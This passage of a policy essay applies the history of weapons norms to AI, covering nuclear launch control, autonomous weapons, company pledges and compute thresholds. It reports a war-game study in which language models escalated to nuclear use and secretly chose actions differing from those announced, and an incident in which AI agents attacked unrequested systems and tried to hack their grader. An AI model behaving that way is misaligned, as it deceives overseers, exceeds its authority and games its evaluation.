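Military value is especially vulnerable to hindsight, because an analyst who knows that a government broke a norm may infer from the violation that it expected a large gain. The feature then predicts the outcome by definition. Evidence from before the violation reduces this risk. That evidence is good for Soviet testing, British bombing and American submarine warfare, where the expected gains are clear from earlier test totals, air force doctrine and war plans, respectively. It is weaker for torture, because the CIA had doubted before 2001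 that coercion worked.

Deterrence may also explain some of the restraint. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason gas was not used on European battlefields, and it may have done as much as any norm to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. Without those two cases, the only successes left are the current pause in nuclear testing and American restraint on mines, and both have come under strain since 2025.

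The hardest objection to answer is that norms may last only when following them requires little sacrifice. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) mocks the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. The table gives this view considerable support, since no norm restricting something of high military value survived. A rule against something nobody wants to do is also rarely tested, so its survival may not be evidence of its strength.

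But norms can change governments' views of what is critical, as with mines in Finland and perhaps with gas before the Second World War. The count may therefore overstate the role of low military value, since some of that effect may come from stigma, which made armies stop looking for uses.

Political conditions outside the seven features may matter too. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise helped produce the treaty on medium-range missiles, and the second test pause began as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

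The evidence that military value matters is still the strongest, because it does not depend only on the count. After 2001 and again after 2022, governments came to believe they had much more to gain from a forbidden act and abandoned limits they had recently defended, even though the law had not changed. France's last nuclear tests are similar evidence that substitutes matter. The evidence for clarity and visibility is weaker. A precise rule that everyone could monitor did not protect merchant ships, but vague limits gave British and German leaders excuses to bomb cities, and tests too small to confirm now give nuclear powers a reason to suspect each other.

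## AI in war: human control of nuclear launch and of autonomous weapons

Governments have begun to discuss two limits on AI in war. One is that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The other would restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by a person. Military value, the best predictor among the nine earlier cases, suggests that the first limit will hold and the second will not. Few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war, but armies in Ukraine already benefit from drones that can finish an attack on their own.

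### What governments have promised about nuclear launch

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on a narrower statement affirming the need for human control over the decision itself. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, without defining "control" or proposing a way to verify it.

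Other nuclear states have said less about AI. Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, and India's reserves it for civilian political leaders. Israel does not officially acknowledge its arsenal. A 2022 North Korean law requires an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though this may mean that officers, not machines, would launch the strike under standing orders.

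In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

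Britain, France and the United States thus voted against a principle much like the one they had adopted in 2022. The resolution went further than the Lima sentence, because it demanded human control over entire command and communications systems. It also came from a body in which most members have no nuclear weapons, a divide that ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists among its limitations. No nuclear power has argued that machines should be free to decide on nuclear war. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American objection that a broader resolution on military AI might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", which is an objection to UN oversight.

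### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In September 2026 the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where China wrote "AI".

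Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China's official account had one line on AI safety, calling for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The most specific claim came a day later, in a television interview with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that he said the leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first limit would forbid the automatic guns that have protected American warships from missiles for decades, while the second would allow them and much else. China's one line on AI did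 not mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

| Date | Commitment | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in both governments' accounts |
| September 2026 | Talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Yes, in both governments' accounts, but with no limit on conduct |
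| November 2026 | AI stays "always under human control" | Yes, in China's account |
| November 2026 | No major military operation without a human | Not in China's account; Bessent described it in an interview |

Thorbecke calls Bessent's version the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. That need not be a weakness, since the limits that lasted longest were mostly ones that leaders had little wish to break. The larger problem is that nobody has defined "major" or "involved". Two years after Lima, the most precise written commitment known to have been made by both governments is still one sentence about nuclear weapons.

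### Where the nuclear line blurs

A nuclear decision starts well before anyone gives an order. Satellites and radars detect what may be an attack, computers combine the signals, and officers judge whether the attack is real. Staff then present options to the leader, who chooses one. Crews check that the order is authentic before they fire.

It is easy to define whether a person gave the launch order, but much harder to define human control at the earlier stages, where AI could filter sensor data, estimate the chance that an alarm is real, rank targets or draft options. A human would still make the final decision, but mostly based on what the software had selected. A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner, so a president might have less than ten minutes to question a recommendation.

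In September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and because he did not trust the new system. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. An officer with a more reliable system might have been less willing to doubt its warning.

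Even a very good warning system would give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without one. Only about 9 percent of alarms would then be real (0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.0001)). An officer who knew only that the system detects 99 percent of attacks could easily think an alarm was almost certainly real. The rule about who gives the order would not prevent that mistake. The 2022 promise comes closer to preventing it because it also covers "informing" the decision, but it does not specify how much of the analysis a human must do.

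Outsiders have almost no way to check compliance with either version. A control room looks the same whether officers or software assess the alarms, and technicians can change the software overnight. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret systems a country has, and what they learned could help an enemy disable those systems. This is an extreme form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Even after a launch, other governments might not be able to tell whether a person had ordered it.

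Most leaders have little reason to cheat, because they would give up their own power over the most important decision they could face. The exception is a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they respond. For that situation, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders to its missiles if the leadership was destroyed. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act, and Soviet officials had rejected a fully automatic version. Automation may also give a government an advantage in bargaining. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

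### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested how AI models would behave if they made the decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The scenarios included a dispute over an ally, a race for resources and a threat to a regime's survival. Twelve games had a deadline.

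In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

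At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The rates for each model were:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

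The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 twice chose slightly less extreme nuclear options, which the accident rule then escalated to all-out war.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without time pressure would have made it look fairly safe. Nuclear escalation seldom deterred opponents, who backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

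Unlike most human leaders, the models treated all-out war as the limit and tactical nuclear weapons as a tool for managing a crisis. Schelling thought that "no nuclear weapons" was the limit both sides could settle on without talking. Payne suggests that the models may lack human fear, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical weapons as usable.

These rates are poor estimates of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The states were fictional, nobody had to live with the consequences, and the rules produced a winner in every game. Some scenarios told a player that its opportunity might not come again, and a loss in a deadline game was final. Payne did not have people play the same games, so part of the aggression may come from the design. Companies have also released several newer models since then.

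Earlier work makes it less likely that the design explains everything. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios. In another study that year, Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to models and national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their responses depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The American officials in the Cold War games that Pauly studied worried about looking like warmongers, whereas Claude and Gemini usually discussed nuclear use in purely practical terms.

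Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Payne's results matter more for planning than for launch decisions. A staff could ask a model for options and give the president the best three. This would comply fully with the Lima sentence on human control, even if the model had never proposed a concession.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition. A 2023 Pentagon directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Red Cross's similar definition covers naval guns that shoot down missiles automatically, and arguably landmines, which explode without anyone choosing the victim.

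China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. A weapon would count only if it was lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate and able to evolve through learning. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so a ban based on this definition would restrict them very little.

The phrase "human control" is also ambiguous. An operator might choose a single tank, let a drone attack any tank within an area marked on a map, or approve targets from a list produced by software. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli army replied that analysts examined each target independently. If the report is accurate, a human was involved in every strike, as Bessent's formula requires, but sometimes had little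 time to judge the target.

### Autonomy in current wars

Israel's Harpy, an autonomous weapon that dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives onto radars it detects. The war in Ukraine has given armies a stronger reason to build such weapons, because both sides jam radio signals so heavily that many remotely piloted drones lose contact before they reach a target. Engineers have therefore built drones that can follow a target on their own for the last few hundred metres once the pilot has marked it. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia was also using the V2U, a drone that could find and choose targets itself.

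Armies can also get around jamming with drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable to carry the pilot's commands, but the cable can snag and limits the range. Remote control still requires a pilot for nearly every drone, while software would let one soldier launch many.

Investigators examining a wrecked vehicle can seldom tell whether a pilot or software chose it as a target. The same drone may work in both modes, and an army can switch between them with an update. It was easier to tell whether a submarine had attacked without warning, because survivors could report it.

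### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN convention on conventional weapons, where all 128 members must agree to any decision. The same forum failed to ban landmines in the 1990s. A review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until after four in the morning on the 21st. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

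The members finally agreed to hold more talks and develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk.

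Votes at the UN General Assembly suggest wider support. In November 2025 one of its committees backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the resolution only called for the Geneva talks to finish drafting elements of an agreement, with a view to later negotiations. Dozens of governments can evidently support that without wanting binding rules soon.

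### Why governments disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that software cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, or recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. They also worry that nobody will be responsible for an unlawful killing if the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer did not foresee the attack. Many think it is degrading for a machine to decide who dies, however accurate it is. The 2025 resolution also cites the risks of an arms race, faster escalation and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups.

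American officials have long argued that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that autonomous weapons could make attacks more accurate. Russia and Israel also argue that existing law is enough. Russia adds that governments should not regulate weapons they have not managed to define. All three have military reasons to avoid new restrictions, since each is a major arms producer and expects its rivals to develop these weapons.

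The argument about accuracy resembles the ones made for precise nuclear weapons and self-destructing mines. It may well be true in some settings, since a radar or a tank looks and behaves differently from most civilian objects. It is much weaker for individual people, because whether someone is a lawful target can depend on what that person intends. Armies have published little test data that could settle the question.

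The objection about responsibility is serious, but answering it does not require a complete ban. A law could make the commander who launches an autonomous weapon responsible for whatever it attacks. Commanders would then have a reason to refuse weapons whose behaviour they could not predict.

### How the two norms compare with earlier ones

The grades below use the same seven features as the earlier cases. Neither norm has a long enough record to judge whether it has held or collapsed.

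| Feature | Humans decide on nuclear use | Limits on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line | Medium: clear at the launch order, vague in warning and planning | Low: governments disagree about which weapons count |
| Visibility | Low: the software is inside secret systems | Low: one drone can work with or without a pilot |
| Military value | Low: leaders want to keep the decision | High: the weapons still work when jamming cuts the radio link |
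| Substitute | High: AI can advise, and missile submarines can survive a first strike | Medium: remote control works, but jamming or cables limit it |
| Reciprocity | Low: a rival would probably not know of a violation | Medium: rivals can copy the weapon but seldom prove who used it first |
| Stigma | High: no government defends letting a machine decide | Medium: many governments object, but major military powers do not |
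| Organisational fit | High: crews train to act only on authenticated orders | Low: armies are building units and tactics around drones |

The rule on nuclear decisions most resembles the present pause in nuclear testing. Both rest on declared policies, and in both cases the leading powers have good substitutes for the forbidden act. Insiders can tell exactly whether they have complied, but outsiders cannot always tell.

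The norm of human control over nuclear launch differs from the norm against nuclear testing in two ways. First, monitors would detect any large nuclear test, but no instrument can detect a change in command software. Second, the cases that the launch norm doesn't clearly cover are more dangerous. A tiny secret test would hardly affect the military balance, but an AI error in a warning system could start a war even if a human gave the order.

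Limits on autonomous weapons most resemble the limits on city bombing before 1940. Governments disagreed then, as they do now, about what the limits covered. Restraint in bombing ended in small steps, each with an excuse, and autonomy is growing in a similar way, from drones that follow a marked target to drones that search for one. The rule that submarines surface to give a warning is another parallel, because a drone that must keep its radio link open gives up much of its advantage, as a submarine did when it surfaced.

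However, everyone could see that a city had been bombed, while not everyone can see whether a weapon acted autonomously. Area bombing also killed civilians on purpose, whereas an army could limit autonomous weapons to attacking ships or radars, so a narrower rule is possible. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest. Such a rule would still allow anti-missile guns and should be easier to keep than a general ban. Following it would still be a military sacrifice in Ukraine, where drones now target individual soldiers.

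### Whether stigma could outweigh military value

Campaigners can reply that this puts too much weight on what generals want today. Armies used landmines for decades before activists made using them shameful, and many governments then gave them up. The UN secretary-general, the pope and the Red Cross have all called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. If enough people find it repugnant to let machines choose human targets, politicians may overrule their armed forces.

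The earlier cases only partly support this argument, because stigma did not stop governments that expected large gains from the forbidden act. The countries that have left the Mine Ban Treaty had once accepted the stigma against landmines.

Stigma probably works best against a weapon that armies don't yet depend on. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, when hardly any army had deployed them. The lasers were also easy to define and, as noted earlier, had a permitted substitute. Governments had a similar chance with autonomous weapons when the Geneva talks began in 2014, but armies now have factories, trained crews and battlefield experience to protect.

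Stigma and military interest mostly both favor human control of nuclear decisions. Public horror at a computer starting a nuclear war reinforces leaders' existing desire to keep the choice for themselves. That horror does much less to limit AI in warning and planning, because few people would be horrified by software that sorts radar signals.

Some observers and former military officials want supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to leave the Geneva forum, where any member can block a decision, and negotiate elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines. About 100 countries could do that without American, Russian or Israeli consent. Their treaty might increase the stigma against these weapons and influence governments outside it, but it would not bind the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva. After its experience with the mine ban, Ukraine would also have little reason to join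 while Russia stayed out.

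## AI development: company pledges and proposed limits

Limits on building and releasing powerful AI models would mostly bind a few companies, whereas limits on AI in war would bind governments. The companies compete for customers and can rewrite their own rules. Several have promised not to build or sell certain things, and some of those promises have come under pressure since 2025.

### Google's promise on weapons

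In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that included a list of "Applications we will not pursue". The list ruled out surveillance that broke international norms, as well as weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed it five days later.

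The new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). In a post explaining them, two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that the technology had changed since 2018 and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The post did not mention the old promises (Fortune, 2025).

Google faced no emergency, but its rivals had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. The stigma behind the 2018 promise came largely from Google's own staff, and by 2025 the company apparently cared less about it than about military business.

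### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Officials said they had no plans for either use Anthropic had excluded, but that a supplier could not dictate what the armed forces did within the law. In late February Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree.

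Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He said that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance. He did not object to such weapons in principle and accepted that national defence might one day require them. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a term the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California suspended the measures that month, finding that they were probably retaliation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

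Anthropic kept its limits at the risk of heavy losses, which makes this the best evidence that a company pledge can survive pressure. Its refusal to drop them did much less to restrain the Pentagon, because other companies were willing to supply it. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement covering classified networks. OpenAI said the deal contained similar safeguards, although the deal allowed use for all lawful purposes. One seller's promise limits a buyer only if the other sellers make the same promise, as the members of the Australia Group do for chemical weapons technology.

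### Promises to pause

In the same week, Anthropic gave up a different promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress got ahead of its ability to follow its safety procedures. The promise covered releasing models as well as developing them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI.

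Anthropic (2026) removed the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published on 24 February. The new version relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that if only one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some asked why any other company should now make such a commitment.

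OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 by adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Britain and France attached a similar condition to the 1925 ban on gas warfare. A gas attack is fairly easy to recognise, but companies can dispute which safeguards are comparable.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, graded risks up to "critical" and allowed further work only on models that scored "high" or lower once safeguards were in place. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. The 2023 rule counted only the danger that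 remained after safeguards, so this plan would not necessarily have broken it. But OpenAI itself judged both how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were enough.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a short pause. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company is delaying its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the time would go to better security and to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most capable) to help improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

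Both measures are moratoria, and they involve much smaller sacrifices than an open-ended stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Why compute looked like a bright line

Lawmakers wanted a standard that did not depend on a company's opinion of its own model. Many chose a compute threshold, which triggers a limit or duty when training a model takes more than a set number of operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same number in a law that year. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

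Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations (6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13), just under the California threshold.

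Compute also seemed easy to observe. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a company would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. It would have to buy the chips from one of a few suppliers, house them and find the electricity to run them.

The threshold of 10^26 operations, however, was never as natural a line as "no gas". Models don't change in kind at that point, just as missiles didn't at the INF Treaty's 500-kilometre limit. Lawmakers used compute as a stand-in for danger, which works only while dangerous models need a lot of compute.

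In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A duty that starts at 10^26 would therefore not cover most of the models that Anthropic, one of the leading companies, released in 2026. California could still regulate Anthropic as a company if any of its models exceeded that threshold, but the law would require a report before release only for the models above it.

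The disclosure also weakens plans for an international agreement. Some of these plans assume that governments could watch every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough, or already are. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. That would preserve some of the threshold's value at the frontier, but probably not for long. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a company could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10^25.

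Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more companies, universities and harmless models. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limits on a company's total research compute may last longer than limits on a single training run.

### Limits on loss, capability and use

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on a different number, perplexity. He suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model remains about the next token in a text, which it learns to predict in the first stage of training, called pretraining. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the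 logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has tracked progress well while many tests have become obsolete, but that it misses what a model learns in later stages. Lorica points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into this stage, which has its own alignment problems.

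Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and his co-authors also warn of an overhang, a stock of better training methods that companies discover but cannot use under the limit. A company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly, and a thief could use the methods at once. All three still support the proposal, because delay is valuable and an imperfect standard could improve over time.

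Limits on capability aim more directly at the danger. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By November he wanted the government to block models that crossed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would still apply after a breakthrough in training methods. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. People could then dispute whether a model has crossed a limit, just as they can dispute whether pain is severe enough to fall under the ban on torture.

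Other campaigners would ban particular uses and behaviours. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its suggested bans included the use of AI in nuclear command, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without human approval. Most people can see what is wrong with these, so stigma could attach to them more easily than to exceeding a set number of computing operations. But the same model may write software for one customer and analyse surveillance records for another, and a ban on the second use leaves the model in place. With weeks left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on the limits.

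A halt to development would be the strictest limit. In March 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading company did. In October 2025 another statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. This ban is less clear than "no further training", which is about as clear as "no gas", because nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence.

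| Line | Clarity | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | High | Partly, while runs need many chips | Better methods need less compute |
| Pretraining loss | Medium | Only with access to the model and data | Later training adds capability |
| Capability | Low to medium | Only with access to the model | Tests can miss abilities |
| Use | High for some acts | Sometimes, after the act | One model has many uses |
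| Halt to all frontier training | High | Partly, through chips and data centres | Companies would give up the most |

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see much of the equipment used for AI. A handful of firms make nearly all advanced AI chips, and satellites can photograph large data centres and their power lines. It is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for, since a company can use the same ones to train a model or answer customers' questions. The great powers had this problem between the world wars, when civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers.

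In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and methods. An inspector could later repeat small parts of the training and see whether the results matched the saved copies. This would make it hard for a developer to pass off a large forbidden run as a small permitted one, but inspectors would still need to know where all the important chips were.

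A finished model's weights are the hardest thing to track. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. Governments could count destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of the weights.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) focuses on how companies divide their computing power. Under the proposal, each company would log every task its chips perform, including the chip hours, the type of work and the model involved. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the share of computing power that went to making AI more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent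 with extra safeguards.

The auditors would also need to know which work counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather include some harmless work than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. They note that counting all of a company's work would be even simpler but would leave no exemption for safety research.

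Outside evaluators can observe things inside an AI company that satellites cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares such evaluators to bank supervisors and calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

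The evaluators could notice a secret training run or a skipped safety test. But they are there at the company's invitation, whereas the INF inspectors had a treaty right to inspect. They may also learn trade secrets, and governments are wary of arms inspectors for the same reason, since monitoring can expose secrets. METR's access to Anthropic also provides no information about laboratories in China.

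Public measures would help a little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they allocate compute. The American government has so far preferred voluntary steps. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies agreed with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

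### What companies expect to gain

Military value predicted the earlier outcomes better than any other feature, and commercial value matters in the same way for AI companies. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has described its potential market as worth $30 trillion, and its stock market listing in November raised $81 billion. The $30 trillion estimate may be wildly wrong, but it can still influence decisions because executives and investors act on what they expect, as American officials did when they came to believe that torture would produce intelligence.

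Karpf argues that a company with so much to gain should not decide how fast the industry moves. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it called for a slowdown, so a shared limit might also protect its lead. Competitors therefore have a reason to distrust any limit it designs, even if its warnings are true.

Governments expect military gains too. Google cited the competition for AI leadership to justify changing its policy, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A government that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage will find it hard to enforce a limit on its own companies.

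Companies that delay their next models can still sell their current ones, which is a partial substitute. In Dean and Larsen's example, serving customers takes 51 percent of compute during a slowdown. Selling current models is a less satisfactory substitute than simulation was for nuclear testing, because a company can lose its customers within months if a rival releases a better model. It works well only if the main competitors slow down together.

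### Whether fear of losing control changes the calculation

Supporters of a slowdown can answer that winning the race may be worth much less than it seems, because a company or government that builds a system it cannot control may harm itself as badly as its rivals. Amodei cites a 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

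Fear of losing control of a powerful AI system could lead a government not to build it, even if it thinks that unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government would gain 100 units if it kept control of the system and lose 1,000 if it did not. Building the system would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing control were below about 9 percent (100 ÷ 1,100).

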